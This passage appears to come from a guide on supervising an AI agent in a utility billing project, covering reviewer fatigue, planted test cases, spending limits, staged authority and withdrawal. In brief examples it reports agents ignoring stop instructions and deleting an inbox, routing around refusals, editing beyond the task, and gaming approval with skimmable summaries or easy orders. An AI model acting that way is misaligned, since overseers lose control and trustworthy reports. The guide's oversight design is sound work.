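As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. No real reviewers took part, and some might slow down instead of becoming careless. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so part of the load there may have led to delay. The shares in the table shouldn't guide any project, but the possibility that less review is safer is worth calculating separately.

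Suppose the company cleaning the billing project's customer records goes bankrupt and the agent takes over the work. It merges duplicate accounts and corrects tariff codes, and a billing specialist must approve each correction. The agent makes 120 approval requests a day. A proper check takes five minutes, so checking them all would take ten hours, but the specialist has two. She can check 24 requests properly or spend one minute on each of the 120.

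On an average day, three of the 120 corrections would do harm, for instance by merging the records of two customers who share a name. Suppose she catches 30% of harmful corrections with a one-minute check and 80% with a careful one.

| Method | Harmful requests among those she reads | Harmful requests stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| One minute for each of the 120 | 3 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Five minutes for 24 chosen at random | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
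| Five minutes for 24 well-chosen requests | 2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Reading fewer requests stops more harm only if they are well chosen. The 24 requests, 20% of the total, must contain more than 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 harmful ones on average, or about 38% of all harmful requests. A rule that selects every merger of accounts with different dates of birth might achieve this. A random sample would stop less harm than skimming everything.

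The utility could also pay for more checking. Five specialists working two hours each would carefully check all 120 requests and stop 2.4 harmful ones a day, 0.8 more than by checking only the well-chosen 24. The extra eight hours cost £480 at £60 an hour, so they are worth paying for if a harmful correction costs more than £600. Otherwise, the other 96 requests should go ahead without approval, provided the team keeps the old records and can restore them.

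### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues collect many ways to keep reviewers alert, some of which other researchers have also suggested. The evidence is stronger for some of these methods than for others.

| Remedy | In the billing project | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send fewer, better-chosen requests | The specialist reads the 24 riskiest corrections | Turan's simulation, and reports of users giving up when requests are constant | Poor selection leaves harm unread |
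| Plant test cases | One known bad correction a day | Measures detection directly; Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether it improves it | Obvious errors flatter the reviewer |
| Separate the reviewer from the beneficiary | Nobody with a target for completed corrections approves them | An established principle of financial control, untested here | An outsider may know less |
| Rotate reviewers | Two specialists alternate weekly | Approvals rose with individual experience in Yu and colleagues' study | Newcomers may be stricter without being more accurate |
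| Practise without AI | The specialist corrects ten records a week unaided | Research on skill loss in other automated work | Takes time from reviewing |
| Record a reason first | She writes her view before seeing the agent's | Experiments in which people thought before seeing advice | Half a minute for each of 24 requests takes 12 minutes a day |

Choosing the requests well should come first, since the other remedies can't make up the missing eight hours. Letting people write permission rules in advance isn't enough. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action did. But approving each action didn't protect them much either, because people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

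It may help to have users review the combined result of an agent's work instead of a stream of commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can undo its own mistakes before the review. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes still awaited the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, users had fewer interruptions and the agents succeeded as often as before. These tests don't show whether people catch more harm in the final review. The system also can't undo a password leak, so it must ask the user before the agent reads a password.

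The billing agent could work the same way on a copy of the customer records. At the end of the day, the specialist would see the old and new values side by side, grouped by type of correction. She might need only one decision for fifty identical postcode changes, leaving her more time for the merged accounts.

Somebody has to make sure that a planted correction never reaches the real records. The specialist should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. One planted case a day gives about 20 results a month. If she catches 16, her true detection rate could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. A month of results is therefore enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two reasonably good ones.

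A reviewer who gives a reason after seeing the AI's suggestion can write "looks fine" 24 times in a row or copy a sentence from the agent's explanation. People also disagree about what counts as a good reason to refuse. When Turan had AI systems play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The specialist and the manager should agree on some examples of harmful corrections before anyone measures how many she catches.

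Recording how long someone takes and what she misses is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. It also encourages people to change their behavior to improve their results. A specialist whose pay depended on her refusals could refuse harmless corrections to look attentive. The utility should use the results to change her workload, the screen or the selection of requests, but not to appraise her.

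### How to read an override rate

The override rate, the share of the AI's proposals that people refuse or change, is easy to count but can be misread. If the specialist refuses 8% of the corrections she reviews in the agent's first month and 2% in its sixth, the agent may have improved, or she may have stopped checking carefully.

If she rarely refuses a good correction by mistake, then:

override rate = share of proposals that are wrong × share of wrong proposals she catches

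Planted cases give an estimate of the share she catches, which makes it possible to work out the rest.

| | First month | Sixth month, agent improved | Sixth month, reviewer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors she catches | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Implied share of wrong proposals | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Wrong proposals approved per 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 80 |

In the last column, the agent is no better than when it started, and four times as many errors reach the customer records. If the board saw only the override rate, it could not tell the two cases apart. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure with the same problem. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, but most of those requests may have deserved approval.

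The estimate depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones, so a second person should recheck a small random sample of approved corrections without seeing the specialist's decision. If the specialist takes less time as the corrections become more complicated, her attention is probably slipping, although practice can also make people faster.

A high refusal rate may come from an agent that makes poor proposals, or from a reviewer who refuses good proposals as often as bad ones, like the judges in Green's account. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the refusals too.

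Even without planted tests, an absence of refusals can suggest that the manager isn't reviewing requests carefully. If 5% of the 60 change requests a month deserved refusal and she judged them all correctly, she would refuse none in only about one month out of 22. Two such months in a row would be a good reason to ask how she reviews requests.

Approvals also shouldn't automatically widen an agent's permissions. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a vendor trains an agent on approvals from tired reviewers, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval whether or not the work is right.

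If the specialist still catches only a fifth of the planted errors after the utility has cut her workload and improved the screen, the utility should stop asking for her signature. The corrections would then go through as automatic decisions, clearly labelled as such for the board, and she could spend her two hours checking finished records and undoing any wrong corrections.

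## Write down the AI's limits and change them on evidence

When a decision goes through without anyone's signature, the project depends on limits people set beforehand. In the billing project, some of those limits are in the ordering agent's settings, some are in the board's minutes, and one is only in the manager's memory. A delegation schedule puts them all in one document. It lists who makes each decision, within what limits, on what information, and when the decision goes to someone with more authority.

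### The pattern in PRINCE2

PRINCE2, a project management method common in Britain, already supplies most of the pattern. In PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by Exception*, each level of management sets tolerances for the level below and, apart from regular reports, hears from that level only when an issue falls outside them. Tolerances can apply to time, cost, scope, quality, benefits and risk, and PRINCE2 wiki's *Exception report* adds sustainability. A project manager who forecasts a breach sends the board an exception report. According to Oxford Brookes University's *Exception report*, it contains the evidence, the impact, the options and a recommendation.

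Unclear limits can slow a project down as well as endanger it. The consultant Portman (2020) describes a project to set up a shared back office, which seemed off track within months. The project manager didn't know which issues he could settle himself, so he escalated all of them. Portman's remedy was a workshop to agree limits for scope, time, budget, risk, quality and benefits.

An AI agent can fit into this structure as one more level below the project manager, but the schedule needs more limits than a PRINCE2 tolerance, and more explicit ones. A junior buyer might place three orders on a busy day and would probably mention by the third how fast the money was going, whereas an agent can place 40 in a minute. If its rule is faulty, as with the overpriced repeat orders, it repeats the mistake at the same speed. Management by exception also relies on the lower level to recognise an exception.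 A person may find an order odd without being able to say why, but an agent may escalate only what someone has told it to escalate.

### One row, field by field

This is the row for repeat orders, which the agent places and the project manager answers for.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Place a repeat order with a supplier the project already uses |
| Decider | Ordering agent |
| Owner | Project manager |
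| Information | Prices, stock, delivery history, list of approved items |
| Limit per action | £2,000, counting every payment the order commits the project to |
| Cumulative limit | £6,000 a day and £55,000 a month |
| Escalation trigger | Price more than 5% above the last order; same item ordered in the past five working days; any limit reached |
| Time allowed for an answer | Two working days |
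| If no answer comes | The order waits, and the request goes to the head of procurement |
| Expiry date | Three months after approval, or the next model update if that is sooner |
| Who can stop the agent | Project manager, finance specialist or sponsor |

A limit on each order does little to limit total spending. Suppose the utility allowed the agent £5,000 per order and the agent placed 40 orders of £4,900 in a month. Every order would be within the limit, but the total would be £196,000 a month, or £2.7 million over 14 months, almost a quarter of the project's budget. ITWeb warns of the same problem with customer refunds, where many small payments can add up to a substantial loss.

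The 30 repeat orders in a normal month cost about £45,000, so a monthly limit of £55,000 leaves some room for a busy one. The agent could then place only 11 orders of £4,900 before it had to stop. But it could place all 11 within minutes, so the row also has a daily limit. If a fault appears on a Tuesday evening, the project can commit at most £6,000 before people return on Wednesday.

The limit also has to cover the whole commitment. A five-year contract for a software licence at £1,900 a year should count as £9,500, not £1,900. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process guidance April 2026* (2026) similarly ties British government departments' delegated limits to the whole-life cost of a project, and it treats spending that needed the Treasury's approval but didn't get it as irregular.

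The entry for silence corrects the agent's old rule, which let an order go ahead if nobody replied within 48 hours. The right default depends on the decision. If nobody replies, an order should normally wait, but a budget warning should go to someone more senior. Waiting can make a delivery late and hold up a team, so the row also lists a second person to ask.

People who write such rules tend to postpone the hard decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran the experiment where self-written rules blocked less overreach than approving each action. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for a time when they might be busy. The participants had no software background,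 and a manager who knows her suppliers might do better. But if most rows in the utility's draft schedule are "ask the manager", most of the decisions still have to be made.

### Build the limits into the payment system

The utility's agent might not follow a written instruction never to spend more than £2,000. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

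A limit is much more dependable when the system that carries out the action enforces it. As ITWeb points out, telling an agent to respect a spending limit offers little protection if the payment system lets it exceed that limit. In the billing project, the agent would have its own login to the purchasing system, which would check each order against the list of suppliers, the £2,000 limit and the running totals, and reject any order that failed. The agent must have no access to the settings or the totals, because a limit it can edit is no more dependable than an instruction. Singapore's government recommends similar measures in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, including restricting agents to approved services and limiting their access to tools and data.

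The purchasing system should also catch duplicates. If a payment request times out, the supplier may still have received it, so the agent could pay twice by trying again. The rule about repeat orders for the same item within five working days sends the second order to a person.

Software limits can't ensure that an agent does only what people wanted. One developer Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed others, which its permissions allowed. The billing agent could likewise spend £1,900 on chairs that nobody needs, so the row includes a list of approved items.

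A refusal can be just as ambiguous. After another developer refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had set. Salerno and colleagues note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. People often want an agent to look for another route, so the person who refuses has to make clear what the refusal covers. If the manager rejects a £3,800 order for monitors, the agent might split it into two orders of £1,900 or go to another supplier. She should be able to choose between "not from this supplier" and "no monitors", and the purchasing system should then block the supplier or the item.

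### Widen in stages

An agent that has never placed an order for the project shouldn't start with authority to spend £55,000 a month. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes how agents in software work usually progress from only proposing actions, to acting with human checkpoints, to acting alone within a narrow range. For the billing project, it helps to split the last step in two.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people check | What the stage can't reveal |
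|---|---|---|---|
| On paper only | Records the order it would place, while people order as usual | Every recorded order | Whether it works correctly in the live purchasing system |
| With approval | Places the orders that a person approves | Every order before it goes out | How it does when nobody corrects it |
| Within limits | Places orders itself | Every order within a day | Mistakes that take longer to appear |
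| With sampling | Places orders itself | A random sample and every unusual order | Rare mistakes outside the sample |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) supports keeping the stages separate, because evidence from a test environment applies to that environment, and evidence that an agent analyses well doesn't show that it acts well. An agent that always chooses the right supplier in its analysis might still send the goods to an old address in the live system.

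Approval rates are a poor basis for moving from the second stage to the third. Suppose the manager corrects the delivery address on each of 60 orders and then approves them all. Her approval rate is 100%, but the agent would have got every address wrong if it had acted alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore also counts approvals without changes. If these rise while people are also reversing more of the agent's actions afterwards, it treats the rise as a reason not to give the agent more freedom, since the reviewer may have stopped looking. Under its approach, the agent's authority widens for one class of action at a time, so 60 good orders for cables don't count towards letting it choose a consultant.

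Someone also has to decide to widen the AI's limits. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent moves up only if its correction rate is low and has fallen, and a person authorises the move. Moves down are automatic. Because the rate must have fallen, an agent that people never needed to correct could not move up, so the utility should set a maximum error rate instead. Weber and Taneja work for a company in this field, and their small pilot measured the quality of an AI's answers, with another AI as judge. It didn't test whether promotion in stages prevents harm, and the case for the stages still rests mostly on common sense.

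### How many clean decisions are enough

If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* decisions, its true error rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Decisions without a mistake | Error rate could still be as high as | Time at 40 orders a month | Time at 30 repeat orders a month |
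|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 week | 10 days |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6 weeks | 2 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7½ months | 10 months |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which criticises the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough. The last row is a serious problem for a project because showing that the error rate is below about 1% would take more than half of the billing project's 14 months, even if all 40 monthly orders counted. A single mistake would raise the number of orders required from about 300 to about 470, more than the 420 repeat orders in the whole project.

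The utility can work out how much evidence it needs from the loss it would accept. Suppose a wrong repeat order costs £300 on average, mostly in staff time and return postage, and the sponsor accepts an expected loss of £500 a month. With 30 orders a month, the highest acceptable error rate is 500 / (30 × 300), or 5.6%. Showing that the agent meets it would take 53 clean orders, which the agent could complete in under two months. If a wrong order cost £3,000, the limit would fall to 0.56% and the agent would need 538 clean orders. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also concludes that a small number of clean results may not be enough evidence. For some actions, even a perfect local record can't justify more freedom, and people should keep approving them.

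These figures assume that the orders are a fair sample of future ones and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Sixty orders for the same printer cartridge are closer to one test than to sixty. The count also has to be of whole orders rather than single steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but completes 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. If a purchase order has six steps and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, about one order in 17 will contain a mistake.

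The team must also choose the 60 orders in advance. If it waits for any 60 correct orders in a row, an agent that gets 5% of orders wrong has a better than even chance of producing such a run within the project's 420 orders.

An AI should have to meet a higher standard of reliability when people supervise it less. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this because a person who reviews an assistant's output can catch its errors, while an agent that acts alone has no one to catch them. An error rate of 5% may be tolerable while the finance specialist checks every order within a day, but not when she checks only six a month.

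A good record can also be misleading, especially if whoever benefits from more freedom can influence the evidence. An agent could collect 60 clean results by placing the easiest orders first. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling for this reason. Evidence can raise an agent's authority up to the ceiling but never above it, so even if all the evidence were false, the damage would stay within a bound people had already accepted. The sponsor might raise the limit per order from £2,000 to £5,000 after a good record but keep the monthly limit at £55,000 whatever the record shows.

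### Evidence from other projects and older versions

The utility could get 300 orders sooner by combining several projects. Three projects with 40 suitable orders a month each would take two and a half months. But the combined error rate could hide a problem in one project. Suppose each project contributes 100 orders and the agent makes three mistakes, all in the billing project. The combined error rate is 1%, but the billing project's is 3%, perhaps because its suppliers quote prices in a different format. The utility could use the combined record to decide at which stage the agent starts in a new project, for instance at the approval stage instead of on paper, and require that project's own results before the agent acts alone.

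When the vendor replaces the model, the same doubt applies to the agent's own record, because 300 clean orders show only how the old version behaved. The new version may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* doesn't allow expired or inapplicable evidence to support a promotion. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, has the organisation rerun a fixed set of tests after an upgrade and automatically lowers the agent's level if the results are worse.

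The utility can give the new version the records behind the 300 old orders and compare its choices with the earlier ones, which takes hours instead of months. If the two versions differ on 12 orders, the finance specialist needs to review only those 12. The comparison tests the new version's choices but not how it behaves in the live purchasing system, so a person should still approve the first few weeks of orders. The vendor also has to announce updates, so the contract could require two weeks' notice and let the utility keep the old version while it tests the new one.

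### A Bayesian policy for adjusting authority

Stages change an agent's authority in a few large steps. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, published in June, proposes a policy that adjusts it at every decision. It treats the AI's authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

executed decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from a process the organisation has already validated. Suppose the billing project's usual method gives a reserve of £300,000 for the transfer of customer records, and the AI recommends £400,000. With α at 0.25, the project sets aside £325,000.

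To choose α, the policy keeps a running estimate of a situation that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the supplier is on track or in trouble. It is Bayesian because it updates the estimate by multiplying the previous probability of each possibility by the AI's new evidence for it, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the probability of trouble was 20% and the AI's evidence points to trouble by 70 to 30, the new probability is

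(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%.

The policy then calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, H × (1 + D) × C. H measures how uncertain the estimate is, D measures how much the estimate has just changed, and C is the expected loss. The policy chooses the α that gives the best expected result after deducting penalties for risk, for departing from the reference, for intervening, and for α multiplied by Belief-at-Risk. It also accounts for how the current choice will affect later ones. The AI's stated confidence doesn't affect α unless something else changes with it.

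In the example, if trouble counts as a loss of 1 and being on track as 0, Belief-at-Risk rises from 0.14 to 0.38 when the AI's evidence arrives. All else being equal, the policy then gives the AI less authority because the AI has warned of trouble. That may suit an investment fund, whose reference is a cautious portfolio. It could harm a project whose usual method is too optimistic, because the reserve would stay small just when the AI had found a reason to increase it.

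The policy also assumes that the organisation has a sound reference and can blend the two recommendations. The project can set a reserve between two figures, but it can't blend a choice between suppliers or a decision on whether to launch. The policy needs a loss for each possible situation and a model of how situations change. An investment fund can estimate these from years of prices, but the billing project has only 14 months of its own data.

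Nobody has shown that the policy works on real organisational decisions. Dixon tested it on simulated markets, and on historical market data with stored AI outputs that he deliberately made worse or better. In the simulations, it scored higher than five simpler rules in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was consistently poor, a rule that moved quickly towards the reference did slightly better. The policy had an advantage in these comparisons because the score was the objective it is designed to maximise. On investment performance, its average rank only equalled that of a simple confidence threshold.

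The historical test is less encouraging. As the quality of the AI's evidence improved, the policy raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing how the policy allocates authority and didn't claim to have found a good trading strategy. Even so, a policy that adjusts to the evidence as intended while results get worse isn't ready to be used to control a project's budget. The billing project can adopt two of the policy's ideas without the mathematics, by keeping a tested fallback and by not giving an AI more authority because it sounds sure.

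### Taking authority back

Taking authority away should be quicker than giving it. If the utility withdraws authority by mistake, people spend some hours approving orders that the agent would have got right. If it leaves a faulty agent running, the loss may be much larger. For the billing agent, any of these events would stop it at once:

- An order above a limit gets through the purchasing system.
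- The agent reaches a blocked supplier or item by another route.
- A data source stops updating.
- The vendor changes the model without notice.
- The owner leaves the project and nobody has replaced her.

Ordinary mistakes call for a numerical trigger. Suppose the agent returns to the approval stage whenever people find at least two wrong orders among a month's 30. If its true error rate is 1%, it will return by chance in about one month out of 28. If the rate has risen to 10%, there is an 82% chance that it will return within the month.

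That holds only while people check all 30 orders. Once the finance specialist samples six, she has an 11% chance of finding at least two wrong ones at the 10% error rate. So during sampling, a single mistake should bring back full checking. That raises the chance of noticing the problem in a given month to 47%, which is still much lower than with full checking. The utility should count this among the drawbacks of sampling.

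An agent near the trigger could move back and forth between stages every few weeks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period to prevent this. The billing project might require 53 new clean orders and the sponsor's signature before the agent acts alone again.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out that an agent's authority tends only to rise, because the evidence that once justified it doesn't disappear by itself. An expiry date counters this gradual rise by making the agent need approval again after three months unless someone reviews the record and renews its permission.

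Withdrawing work from the agent is practical only if people can take it over. The stop control should disable the agent's login, since the agent might not act on a message telling it to stop. The manager then needs a list of placed but undelivered orders, including any that timed out, or she may order the same goods again. If a purchase takes 15 minutes by hand, 30 orders a month take seven and a half hours, and someone who still knows how to do the work must have those hours free.

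The last requirement is the easiest to neglect while the agent is working well. The billing project could therefore have staff place three orders a month themselves and switch the agent off for one day every quarter. The team could then discover problems, such as not being able to find the supplier's phone number, while they do little harm.

### The schedule for six decisions

The completed schedule includes decisions that people make with the AI's help, because the limits on those decisions determine what the AI can escalate and to whom. The limits for minor changes come from the project's existing rules, which let the manager approve up to £25,000 and give the stage a cost tolerance of £100,000. If the test on old change requests showed that the AI was better on the cases where it was confident, the row for minor changes would be split in two, and the AI would at first decide its share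 only on paper.

The budget warning is the only row in which the project manager can't stop the AI. She may have reasons to delay bad news, so only the sponsor can switch the warnings off.

| Decision | Decider | Owner | Information | Limit per action | Cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a repeat order | Agent | Project manager | Prices, stock, delivery history, approved items | £2,000 | £6,000 a day, £55,000 a month |
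| Choose a new supplier | Project manager; agent compares bids | Project manager | All bids, dated accounts, references | £50,000 | £150,000 a stage |
| Assign a routine task | Agent | Team leader | Skills that team leaders entered, calendar; no performance data | Three days' work | Each person's contracted hours |
| Approve a minor change | Project manager; AI estimates effects | Project manager | The request first, the AI's estimate afterwards | £25,000 | £100,000 a stage |
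| Warn of a budget breach | AI | Sponsor | Spending to date, task durations, rehearsal results | May warn, may not withhold a warning | None |
| Go live | Board; AI supplies forecasts | Sponsor | One-page gate paper, searchable test log | One launch, for the customers named in the paper | Not applicable |

| Decision | Escalation trigger | Time allowed for an answer | If no answer comes | Expiry date | Who can stop the AI |
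|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a repeat order | Price up more than 5%, possible duplicate, or limit reached | Two working days | Order waits; request goes to head of procurement | Three months or model update | Project manager, finance specialist, sponsor |
| Choose a new supplier | Price above £50,000, or only one bid | Five working days | No order | Signing of the contract | Project manager, head of procurement |
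| Assign a routine task | Nobody qualified is free, or the person objects | Four working hours | Task waits; project manager assigns it | Three months or model update | Team leader, project manager |
| Approve a minor change | Either limit reached | Five working days | Change doesn't go ahead | End of the stage | Project manager |
| Warn of a budget breach | Forecast more than 5% over the stage budget | Three working days | Warning goes to the sponsor; no new optional spending | End of the stage or model update | Sponsor only |
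| Go live | Unresolved fault affecting more than 1,000 customers | Until the board meeting | No launch | 30 days after approval | Project manager, sponsor |
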